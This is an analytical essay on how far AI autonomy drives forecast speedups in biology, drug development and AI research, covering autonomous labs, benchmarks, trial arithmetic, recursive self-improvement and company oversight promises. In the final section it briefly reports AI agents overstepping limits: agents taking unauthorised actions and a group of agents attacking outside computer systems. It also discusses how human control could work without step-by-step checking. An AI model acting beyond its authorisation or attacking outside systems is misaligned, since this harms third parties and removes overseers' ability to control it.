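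In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe each round of experiments. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each plate with room to test 78 mixtures four times. After a program checked that the robots could carry out the designs, the robots filled the wells, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the wells glowed, because the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on its hypotheses and designed the next round. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

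People did a lot of the practical work. Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients, loaded them into the machines, and wrote all the protocols the robots followed. When GPT-5 flagged that identical mixtures were giving very different results, the staff changed several of the stock solutions and tested them by hand. The typical variation between identical mixtures fell from over 40% on some early plates to 17%. The staff also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, though most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of "protocol improvements and reagent handling" among the project's limitations.

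People also limited what GPT-5 could design. The checking program fixed the layout of each plate, the controls and the permitted volumes, so GPT-5 could choose the mixtures but not the kind of experiment. Only two of the 480 plates in the main six rounds had serious design flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well contained only two sugars. However, this error rate includes only designs that passed the check, and the team had to generate twice as many as it needed because some failed. A failed design used almost no resources at that stage. Biologists can't screen most ideas this easily, because a computer can check whether a robot can run an experiment but not whether the hypothesis is any good.

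It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped after the third round, when the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools, more measurements and the paper with the best published recipe. At about the same time, Ginkgo's staff improved the bacterial extract and changed the DNA. A conventional optimisation program with the same materials and number of plates would be a useful comparison.

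The saving depends on work outside the robotic plates. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests in small tubes, where the winning mixture produced about ten times as much protein per litre as it had on the plates, probably because it got more oxygen. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's published results, so the two mixtures were not tested side by side. The gains may also be specific to the test protein. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts.

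The reactions took only five days of the six-month project, in six rounds of 20 hours each. The rest of the time went on tasks such as preparing materials, solving problems and running hundreds of plates through a limited number of machines. When the laboratory was busy, some plates sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours. More robots and fewer human delays could therefore greatly speed up this kind of research.

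### Other AI laboratories and tests

GPT-5 had less freedom in the Ginkgo project than a principal investigator, because people chose the goal and the method. OpenAI gave a model more freedom in a later chemistry project at a laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. According to OpenAI, the model reviewed the literature, proposed an unexpected idea, and helped design and analyse the experiments. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, and the model produced a finding that human chemists could evaluate. OpenAI calls this an early result.

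In an earlier project, GPT-5 changed a standard procedure for copying pieces of DNA, and OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the changes made it 79 times more efficient. Research doesn't speed up by the same factor, because if the old procedure already produced enough DNA for the next step, getting 79 times as much saves very little time. It could, however, allow some experiments that need far more.

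Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) announced in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* that Google DeepMind would open its own robotic laboratory in Britain in 2026 to look for new materials, such as better superconductors. Google's Gemini models would direct robots that make and measure hundreds of materials a day, and a team of researchers would oversee the work. At 300 a day, the laboratory would make and measure about 110,000 materials a year. But some useful properties take months to measure, however quickly a robot can make the material. Testing whether a battery material survives 1,000 charges of four hours each takes more than five months.

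An AI running an experiment has to understand the latest result before it can decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that test this skill. OpenAI built it with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). The tasks use data from real experiments, including microscope images, instrument readings, plates of bacterial colonies, and gels that separate fragments of DNA or protein into bands by size. Earlier tests often used images that scientists had selected for publication, which tend to be clearer than what people see at the bench. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas.

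BioBasicsBench uses experiments that people had already done, so the agent doesn't run a laboratory. An agent that did well on it would be a better adviser but would not have shown that it could plan a laboratory's work for the next month. The table compares the benchmark with the two robotic laboratories.

| Project | Who loads samples | Who fixes faults | Who sets limits | Who judges results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
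| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Ginkgo's staff load ingredients; robots fill the wells | Ginkgo's staff, sometimes after GPT-5 points out a problem | People, through the checking program | GPT-5 between rounds; people check its conclusions |
| BioBasicsBench | People, before the test | No equipment for the AI to run | People, who choose the tasks | The AI interprets the data; OpenAI measures how well it does |
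| Google DeepMind's British laboratory | Robots make the materials; the announcement doesn't say who supplies the machines | Not said | Researchers oversee the work | Not said |

### AI in charge of people at the bench

There is less evidence about whether AI can direct technicians. A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 comes fairly close to testing this, because it measured whether AI helps people do laboratory work by hand. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch,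 which was the trial's most demanding measure.

The AI group did do better at 16 of the 17 steps, but the steps weren't independent. The same people attempted all of them, so a few skilled participants could have raised the AI group's results at nearly every step. If the steps had been independent and AI had made no difference, a result that good would have happened about once in 7,000 trials. The trial could also have missed a real benefit on its main measure, the share of people who finished. If AI had doubled that share from 5% to 10%, about four people would have finished in one group and eight in the other, which a trial of this size can't distinguish from chance.

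In the trial, however, AI only gave advice. Participants decided when to ask for help and whether to follow it, and no AI assigned or checked their work. They were also beginners, whereas a virtual biologist would direct trained technicians. The result does suggest that mid-2025 models couldn't reliably make up for a lack of practical skill, and that a laboratory therefore couldn't have replaced its technicians with untrained people following AI instructions. To test whether AI can direct laboratory work, researchers could randomly assign experienced technicians to do the same project under either an AI or an experienced scientist.

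Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested AI agents on an important part of a principal investigator's job, deciding which experiment to run next. They took 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics and gave five agents the evidence that the laboratory had at the time. They graded each answer on about 20 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

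In one task, four treatments killed cells, and one of them also strongly activated a set of genes linked to a signalling pathway called NF-κB. Nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. If each experiment took three weeks and the laboratory could run only one at a time, this mistake would delay the answer by three weeks. It would waste only some materials if robots could run both experiments at once.

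A one-sentence hint corrected some of these mistakes. When Reilly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints led it to the right decision in all five cases where they tried this. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. But the people who wrote the hints knew the answers, and knowing which consideration matters is a large part of a good principal investigator's skill.

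The scores may understate the agents' ability. The laboratory may not have made the best decision, so an agent could have lost marks for a better idea. The team also reworked tasks that a model solved too easily. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it benefits if AI developers think their models need them.

The Ginkgo project provides a little more evidence on AI judgement. In the first three rounds, another AI model acted as principal investigator and scored GPT-5's designs. Smith and colleagues found top-performing mixtures among both high- and low-scoring designs. The results also kept improving in later rounds without this scoring, so the AI reviewer may have added nothing.

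### Waiting for cells, animals and patients

An autonomous laboratory could start the next experiment as soon as the last one finished, even at three in the morning. How much time this saves depends on how long the experiments take. If each one takes a time $w$ and people need a further time $h$ to analyse the result and plan the next, removing the human delay speeds up the work by a factor of

$$\frac{w+h}{w}$$

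Suppose the human work in an experiment takes two days. Eliminating those two days would make an experiment with a 20-hour reaction, like Ginkgo's, 3.4 times as fast. An experiment with cells that need three weeks to grow would be only 1.1 times as fast, and a six-month animal study would speed up by about 1%.

Much of medical research involves long waits. Amodei writes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and human experiments often take years. Studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. He accepts in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years of his forecast without yet knowing it.

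Scientists can sometimes avoid a wait by changing the method. Cell-free protein synthesis, for example, lets them make a protein without first putting its DNA into living cells and waiting for the cells to grow. Ginkgo's staff still had to grow bacteria to make the extract this method uses, but they could make the extract in bulk and freeze it. An AI that found many such shortcuts would save more time than one that only worked through the night. This supports Amodei's view that intelligence can gradually get round physical limits, although tests on patients are much harder to replace than work with living bacteria.

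Human trials also limit what an AI can do, even if it directs technicians or controls robots. It can't order patients to take a drug, and doctors have to monitor them long enough to see whether the drug helps and whether it causes harm.

The regulatory pipeline can greatly limit how much AI speeds up drug development. Amodei says a drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the American or European pipeline. Suppose discovery takes five years and the pipeline takes 7.5. If AI cut discovery to six months, the drug would reach patients in 8 years instead of 12.5, about 1.6 times as fast. The table shows what happens if AI or regulators shorten either stage.

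| Discovery | Regulatory pipeline | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years | None |
| 6 months | 7.5 years | 8 years | 1.6 times |
| No time at all | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 1.7 times |
| 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8.3 times |

Cutting the pipeline to one year would save more time than making discovery instantaneous. For a tenfold speedup, the whole process would have to fit into 15 months. If discovery took six months, nine would be left for testing and approval, the same time the mRNA COVID vaccines took. Those vaccines could be tested quickly because large numbers of people were catching COVID within weeks. Testing a drug to slow Alzheimer's takes longer because doctors have to wait for patients in the comparison group to get worse.

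### Amodei's ways to shorten or avoid the wait

Amodei's first answer is that AI will design drugs with larger effects, which need smaller trials. The statistics support him. Let $d$ be a drug's average effect divided by how much patients typically differ from each other. A standard trial, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each of two groups. A weak drug with $d = 0.2$ needs 800 patients in total. A drug four times as effective needs only 50.

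Cutting the number of patients shortens a trial by a smaller factor, because the follow-up time stays the same. If doctors recruit 20 patients a month and follow each one for a year, the first trial takes 52 months. The second, with one-sixteenth as many patients, takes 14.5 months, which reduces the length by a factor of only 3.6.

Small trials also reveal less about safety. In the 50-patient trial, only 25 people receive the drug. If none of them has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 11%. That risk may be acceptable in a drug for a cancer that would otherwise kill most patients within a year, but not in a pill that healthy people take for decades. When few people in the comparison group would catch a disease, even a perfectly effective vaccine needs a large trial to show that it works.

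Amodei has suggested in an interview that better drugs could shorten clinical trials to about one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this kind of optimism flawed, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. Amodei partly agrees. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects some drugs to move faster without rule changes, but also asks regulators to prepare for faster approvals and new kinds of evidence. They disagree about how much faster trials would become if drugs improved without such reforms.

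He also expects simulation and data analysis to replace some steps. For example, he suggests using a synthetic control arm, in which researchers compare treated patients with data from earlier patients or a model instead of recruiting a comparison group. This would halve recruitment in the 800-patient trial and cut the total time from 52 months to 32, but it would save little more than a month in the 50-patient trial. Earlier patients may also have differed in health or care, which could make a useless drug look effective.

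Surrogate endpoints could save more time. These are early signs, such as a substance in the blood, that doctors measure instead of waiting for the outcome they care about. If a reliable sign appeared after three months, the 50-patient trial would take 5.5 months instead of 14.5. Showing that a sign is reliable is difficult, because a drug might improve it without helping the patient. Usually, some trials must run long enough to measure both the sign and the outcome. Amodei suggests that AI could check such signs by analysing large datasets. This would work best where the data already cover similar drugs, and less well for the entirely new kinds of therapy that he also expects.

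His remaining answer is that researchers can develop many drugs in parallel. Ten times as many trials would normally need ten times as many volunteers, but if each drug were four times as effective, the trials would need fewer volunteers in total than today. His answers therefore strengthen each other. If AI also reduced the 90% failure rate in trials, regulators would handle fewer failures for each success.

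Even if researchers work in parallel, they can't deliver a drug before its trials finish. Suppose powerful AI lets researchers discover drugs ten times as fast, with the first of these drugs entering the pipeline after six months and each taking 7.5 years to get through it. Patients would get new drugs at the old rate for the first 8 years and at ten times that rate for the next two. They would have received the usual five years' worth of new drugs after five years, and 28 years' worth after ten. If the pipeline took one year, the ten-year total would be about 87 years' worth. Scientists might make a century's worth of discoveries in either case, but with today's trial times most of the resulting treatments would reach patients after Amodei's 5 to 10 years had ended.

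## Which promised speedups depend on which assumption

Some of the promised speedups need much less autonomy than others. Chemists could design drugs in months with AI that never chooses a goal or directs an experiment, and AI research at Anthropic has already sped up while people kept setting its direction. A tenfold speedup in biology is less certain, because it needs AI that can get laboratory work done and enough copies of it to do most of the thinking. A decade of research in a year is plausible only where experiments are quick.

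### Removing one kind of autonomy at a time

One way to find out what a claim depends on is to take away a single dimension of autonomy, leave the other four as the forecaster describes them, and ask whether the claim still holds. The table does this for four claims:

- *Tenfold discovery in biology* is Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.
- *Drug design in months* is Hassabis's hope for the stage before clinical trials.
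- *Faster AI research* here means at least twice the former pace.
- *A decade of research in a year* is the possibility Altman raised in *The Gentle Singularity*, applied here to any field.

A claim stands if the promised figure is still plausible under the restrictions, weakens if the speedup would probably be smaller or need extra conditions, and fails if the figure is unattainable. The restrictions apply to agents and not to specialised programs such as AlphaFold, because those programs only return a result for the query a scientist enters.

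| Autonomy removed | Tenfold discovery in biology | Drug design in months | Faster AI research | A decade of research in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length: agents do only tasks that would take a person a day or less | Weakens: people have to join the pieces | Stands | Stands | Weakens: people have to join the pieces ten times as fast |
| Intervention: a person approves each day's worth of work before the agent continues | Weakens: approvals take up scientists' time | Stands | Stands | Weakens: needs approvals around the clock |
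| Choice of goal: people choose every research question | Weakens: people may overlook the same discoveries | Stands | Stands | Weakens: people have to choose ten times as fast |
| Copies and speed: one copy per scientist, working at her speed | Fails: too little labour | Stands: ordinary software does the searching | Weakens: almost none of the copy's work could go to waste | Fails: too slow |
| Physical reach: agents can only give advice | Fails: people still do all the bench work | Stands if a few rounds of testing are enough | Stands: the experiments are programs | Stands in mathematics and computing, fails in most laboratory science |

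Drug design in months would still be possible whichever assumption about autonomy is removed, because it depends mainly on how accurate the predictions are. A chemist can choose the target, start the search and decide which molecules to make. If her laboratory takes six weeks to make and test each batch, four batches take about five and a half months, whether she or an agent is in charge. Twenty batches would take more than two years, and an agent that planned each batch overnight would save only a few weeks. Better predictions would save far more time by making most of the batches unnecessary.

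Faster AI research is also largely achievable without highly autonomous AI. When METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, people were still setting the goals, and most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant. To double her output, a researcher can spend four hours on each eight-hour piece of work that agents do for her, which is plenty of time to approve the pieces and combine them.

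The claim weakens if she has only one copy that works at her own speed. Even if it worked all 168 hours of the week, she would have 5.2 times as much labour as before, and Redwood Research guesses that researchers have to become about five times faster to double the pace. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that agents working in parallel solve problems faster but add much less ability to solve harder ones. If he is right, a company with fewer copies would mostly just take longer to solve problems.

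For a tenfold gain in biology, the scientist's four hours a day would shrink to 48 minutes. With week-long tasks, she could spend that time in one four-hour block each week. Shorter tasks or compulsory approvals would split the block into five, and she would have to refamiliarize herself with the project each time. That would be difficult but might be workable.

The effect on biology is harder to predict if people choose every question. Scientists already pursue the projects they think best, so if they ran ten times as many, they would rate the extra ones lower. If each extra project were half as likely to lead to a major discovery, the rate of discovery would rise by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. But Amodei says that successful projects were often ones few people thought promising. If experts rank projects that poorly, the extra projects may be no worse than the rest, and people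 could keep choosing the questions as long as somebody funded the unpopular projects.

Removing either of the other two assumptions weakens the forecast more. One copy per scientist supplies about half the labour needed for a tenfold gain. Three copies would be enough if each worked as well as the scientist and never stopped, so the forecast doesn't obviously need millions. It is harder to make up for AI being unable to do physical work. If bench work takes half of the staff's time, they can at most double their experiments, however many copies advise them.

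Doing a decade of research in one year requires the same tenfold speedup as Amodei's forecast, but in a field where projects take two years, none of the extra projects would finish within that year.

Mathematics and computing mostly avoid this problem, so the main obstacle there is approval. To go ten times faster, a project that used to finish five eight-hour pieces of work a week would have to finish 50. An agent working at ten times human speed needs 48 minutes for each piece, but if it has to wait until the next morning for its supervisor's approval, the project still finishes only one piece a day, as it did before. Supervisors working in shifts around the clock could keep up with 50 pieces a week if they checked each one within about two and a half hours.

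### How much of the work people can keep

The 48-minute allowance is a case of Amdahl's law, which also limits how much extra copies can speed up a single project. Suppose a project takes a time $T$, and AI makes a share $p$ of it $s$ times faster. That share now takes $pT/s$, while the rest still takes $(1-p)T$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup:

$$\frac{T}{(1-p)T + pT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

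If the work people still do takes 10% of the project's original time, the project can't go more than 10 times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. If that work takes 20%, the limit is 5 times faster.

| Share of the original time that people keep | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
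| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

Once AI is 50 times faster than people, making it even faster adds little to the overall speedup. If people keep the tasks that now take 10% of the time, an infinitely fast AI would raise the speedup only from 8.5 to 10. Cutting people's share to 5%, with AI still 50 times faster, would raise it from 8.5 to 14.5.

AI can also create work for people. If checking its results takes another 10% of the project's original time, the speedup drops from 8.5 to 4.6. Even without that checking, the human part grows from 10% of the project's time to 85%, although it takes no longer than before. OpenAI expects this shift among its own researchers, writing that the least automatable tasks will take a larger share of their effort and become the important bottlenecks.

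### Running more projects at once

Amdahl's law limits how quickly a project can finish. Suppose a three-year biology project consists of 24 months of waiting for cells and animals and 12 months of a scientist's work. If AI did 90% of that work 50 times faster, the project would still take just over 25 months, which is only 1.4 times as fast. But a field can also progress faster by running more projects.

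However, the scientist now spends 1.2 months on each project instead of 12, so she can complete ten times as many by running about 21 at once instead of three. Waiting for cells to grow doesn't stop her, because 21 sets can grow at the same time. Amodei's tenfold speedup comes largely from running projects in parallel like this. The first of these projects would still take more than two years to finish, and the laboratory would need money, equipment and staff for all of them.

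A scientist can wait for several experiments at once, but she can give her attention to only one project at a time. If each project still needed six months of her time, she could only double the number she finishes, and extra copies of the AI wouldn't help. A field with slow experiments can still speed up tenfold, but only if people spend about a tenth as much time on each project.

Some projects also have to build on earlier ones, and Amodei allows for this by assuming that "a few tries" are enough. He thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Five to ten years would then leave room for five to ten successive attempts, each with many drugs in parallel. If each attempt took eight years, there would be time for only one.

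### Anthropic's three futures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three ways that AI development could go:

- *The trend stalls.* AI stops improving, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, or because more data and computing power can't produce good judgement. Companies still spread today's AI more widely, and 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.
- *The gains compound.* AI does much of AI development, while people set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
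- *AI builds its successors.* This is full recursive self-improvement. People mostly oversee and verify the work, and the pace depends on computing power and how efficiently AI systems learn to use it.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks the evidence points to compounding gains. In that future, people keep the two jobs that the removal test suggests matter most for judgement, yet their output rises a hundredfold or a thousandfold. By Amdahl's law, 100 people can do the work of 10,000 only if they spend no more than 24 minutes on what used to be a 40-hour week of work. To do the work of 100,000, they must spend less than two and a half minutes on it.

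Anthropic also describes setting directions as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that means between 1% and 9%, the maximum speedup is between 11 and 100 times. The work of 10,000 people would be just possible at the top of that range, but the work of 100,000 would require AI to take over some of the directing too.

In an organisation of 10,000 people, the 100 most senior can set the direction because everyone below them makes smaller choices about which methods to use and which results to trust. If AI made those choices well, 100 people could run an organisation of that size. They would still direct the research, but they would see only a small part of the results themselves.

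### How much of the science needs self-improving AI

Little of the promised science clearly requires full recursive self-improvement. A chemist can use the same software to design a drug whether people or AI built it. Amodei's tenfold speedup could begin with powerful AI built by people, though self-improving AI might start it sooner and make later models much better.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that automating their work could make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. That range includes a decade of AI research in a year. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, has suggested that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year. But these are estimates of progress in AI, and a medical researcher would benefit only if the new models were also better at medicine.

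Anthropic thinks the skills needed for automated AI research would transfer to the rest of science. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the inference that AI with general abilities will follow soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how the first could happen without the second. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code and parts of mathematics, without improving as fast at anything else. They admit that this division is a strong simplification and that narrow progress may eventually improve broad capabilities too.

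Even if the skills did transfer, scientists would still have to wait for some results. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". There may also be a more direct way to help science. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that temporarily limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and computing power to applied tools such as AlphaFold. This would suit drug design well but do less for Amodei's virtual biologist, which needs better general models.

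### Has the overall pace changed?

People at AI companies do many tasks faster than they used to, but it is harder to tell whether AI itself is improving faster as a result. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

In early 2026, Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with a clearly better model in less than three months, then released Mythos two months later. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might have begun, but that it was too early to tell.

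Later measurements conflicted. Fist and Khan point out that Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5 suggests its models have moved onto a higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August. Both could be right, because if Anthropic sped up while its rivals didn't, it could catch up with or overtake them without much change in the industry's trend.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. In October, METR found that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, which seems to contradict this. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause.

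The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, Anthropic's pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. In that case, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a large effect but less than a doubling. The pace may also have changed between the two assessments. The 80% figure is only a guess, and it relies on Anthropic's internal index of AI capability.

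In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Woodhouse argues in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that if the pace has doubled, Anthropic has largely met that definition, but a company can double its pace long before it has such a system.

### Could the speedup keep itself going?

AI could give AI research a single speedup, or each improvement could lead to the next. Cunningham and colleagues work out what the second case would require. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without added researchers or computing power.

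Progress is hard to sustain because ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level) has roughly tripled each year, while research effort has also tripled. On these figures, whenever efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same rate. For the process to sustain itself, AI has to supply that extra effort.

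They multiply three numbers to test whether it does. The return to research is 1, because efficiency and effort grew equally fast. The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms is about 6.5, measured on a scale based on Epoch's index. The remaining number, $r$, is the proportional increase in research productivity from each additional point on that index. The acceleration sustains itself if

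$$1 \times 6.5 \times r > 1$$

which requires $r$ to be at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6. In practical terms, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes researchers roughly 50% more productive when they would need to be 100% more productive.

Even with a product of 0.6, AI amplifies improvements that come from elsewhere. An initial improvement leads to a second one 0.6 times its size, then a third 0.36 times its size, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. The improvements then stop unless the company adds more people or chips.

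Cunningham and colleagues stress that this conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times a year. At ten times a year, with the other inputs unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the 9% comes from reports by AI companies' own engineers, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

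Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, where he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7. Multiplying several uncertain inputs can turn small disagreements about each one into a gap this large. According to Noahpinion, Naam argues that each gain in AI capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and that continued acceleration would require exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign of an acceleration when he wrote in September 2026. METR's later findings at Anthropic weaken that observation, but they don't affect his argument about diminishing returns.

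Greater autonomy wouldn't remove that problem. Naam argues that returns would diminish even if AI did all the research and coding, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue that full automation wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also say AI may produce a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that ends when AI has improved the parts it is good at. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as efficient. A doubling of Anthropic's pace could be such a spurt.

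According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics. He argues that in both fields a very persistent AI can find many results that people could have found but didn't, and that in mathematics AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. The comparison is most convincing for work such as making code run faster, where a test quickly shows whether an idea worked. It is less convincing for designing a new kind of model, because researchers may have to train a large one to see whether the design works.

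Amdahl's law gives another reason why past data may understate future speedups. The ceiling on the overall speedup doubles from 5 times to 10 times if AI's share of the work rises from 80% to 90%, and reaches 100 times if the share rises to 99%. Most of the possible gain comes as the share approaches 100%, which fits Fist and Khan's view that a dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies near full automation. They cite a simple METR forecast that AI will handle over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but the remaining tasks could take much more than 1% of the time.

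Others expect full automation sooner. After METR's assessment, TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at not far below 50%. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and asked whether their forecasts should depend so heavily on the exact points on one graph.

### When more output slows science

Producing more research could even slow science if people have to search through it for the results that matter. Anthropic's code-review bottleneck and surplus of ideas are mild forms of this problem.

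Suppose scientists in a field publish 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 are important, and they have time to read them all. With AI, they publish 8,000, of which 200 are important, but they still have time to read only 1,000. If they can't tell in advance which papers matter, they will find only 25 of the important ones, a quarter as many as before.

AI could also help with the reading. If it removed 90% of the unimportant papers and kept all the important ones, 980 would remain. Scientists could read all of those and would learn about twice as many important results as before AI. But if the filter also discarded half of the important papers, only 100 important ones would be left, no more than scientists read before AI. Unconventional papers would probably be the hardest for the filter to recognise as important, and Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries that experts overlooked.

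## Human oversight and the autonomy the forecasts need

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they want people to stay in control of AI. But if AI made research ten times faster, a scientist would have only 48 minutes for each eight-hour piece of work, too little to follow how the AI did it. At that speed, people could stay in control only if they could do so without checking most of the work. That is possible in some kinds of research, but in 2026 agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic did things that nobody had authorised.

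### What the companies have promised

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its automated researcher would work "under human supervision". It said the decision to go further must depend on its ability "to preserve human control" and on democratic choices, and admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It also promised to slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, although OpenAI itself would make that judgment.

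Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a law under which outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model's release.

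In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He had two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he thought companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all", and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer. He proposed three steps:

- Companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the companies follow their own safety practices.
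- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of dangerous capability that call for extra safeguards. Kahn reports that this framework and its equivalents at OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, and that Pachocki wants them to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis has also backed Amodei's September essay.

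Most of these commitments aim to prevent disasters. A company could keep them and still let AI choose the hypotheses, run the experiments and decide which results to believe, as long as the AI did nothing dangerous. OpenAI goes further by promising supervision, but it hasn't said how much of the work its supervisors would see.

### The charge of inconsistency

The argument that the commitments contradict the forecasts has three premises:

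1. The largest speedups need AI to do work that people don't check step by step.
2. The companies promise meaningful human control.
3. Control without step-by-step checking isn't meaningful.

If all three are true, the companies can have the largest speedups or the control they promise, but not both.

Arithmetic supports the claim that large speedups rule out step-by-step checking. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on a task that would take a person 40 hours. A researcher who wants to double her output can spend 20 hours overseeing the task, or 72 seconds on each action. For a tenfold gain she has 14 seconds per action, and for a hundredfold gain less than 1.5 seconds. She might read a command in 14 seconds, but she could rarely judge whether it was a good idea. Drug design is an exception because making and testing the molecules takes most of the time, so approving an agent's plans between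 batches would add little delay.

The companies have promised fairly clearly that people will control AI systems in a weak sense, meaning that the systems will stay within the limits people set and people will be able to stop them. They have hardly promised control in a stronger sense, in which people also decide what the systems study and which results to accept. Amodei's warnings about losing control concern the weak sense, since he worries about AI causing catastrophes and not about scientists losing their say over research. OpenAI's staff still have the stronger kind of control, but for the future Pachocki aims only to keep people "a part of" the process.

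The claim that control requires step-by-step checking is the easiest to dispute. The head of a laboratory doesn't watch her students measure every liquid, yet few people would say she has lost control of it. She chooses the projects, reads the results and can stop an experiment. This works because bad work usually shows up in the results, little harm happens before she sees them, and her students aren't trying to hide anything. If AI research met the same conditions, people could control it without checking each step.

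### Checking results instead of steps

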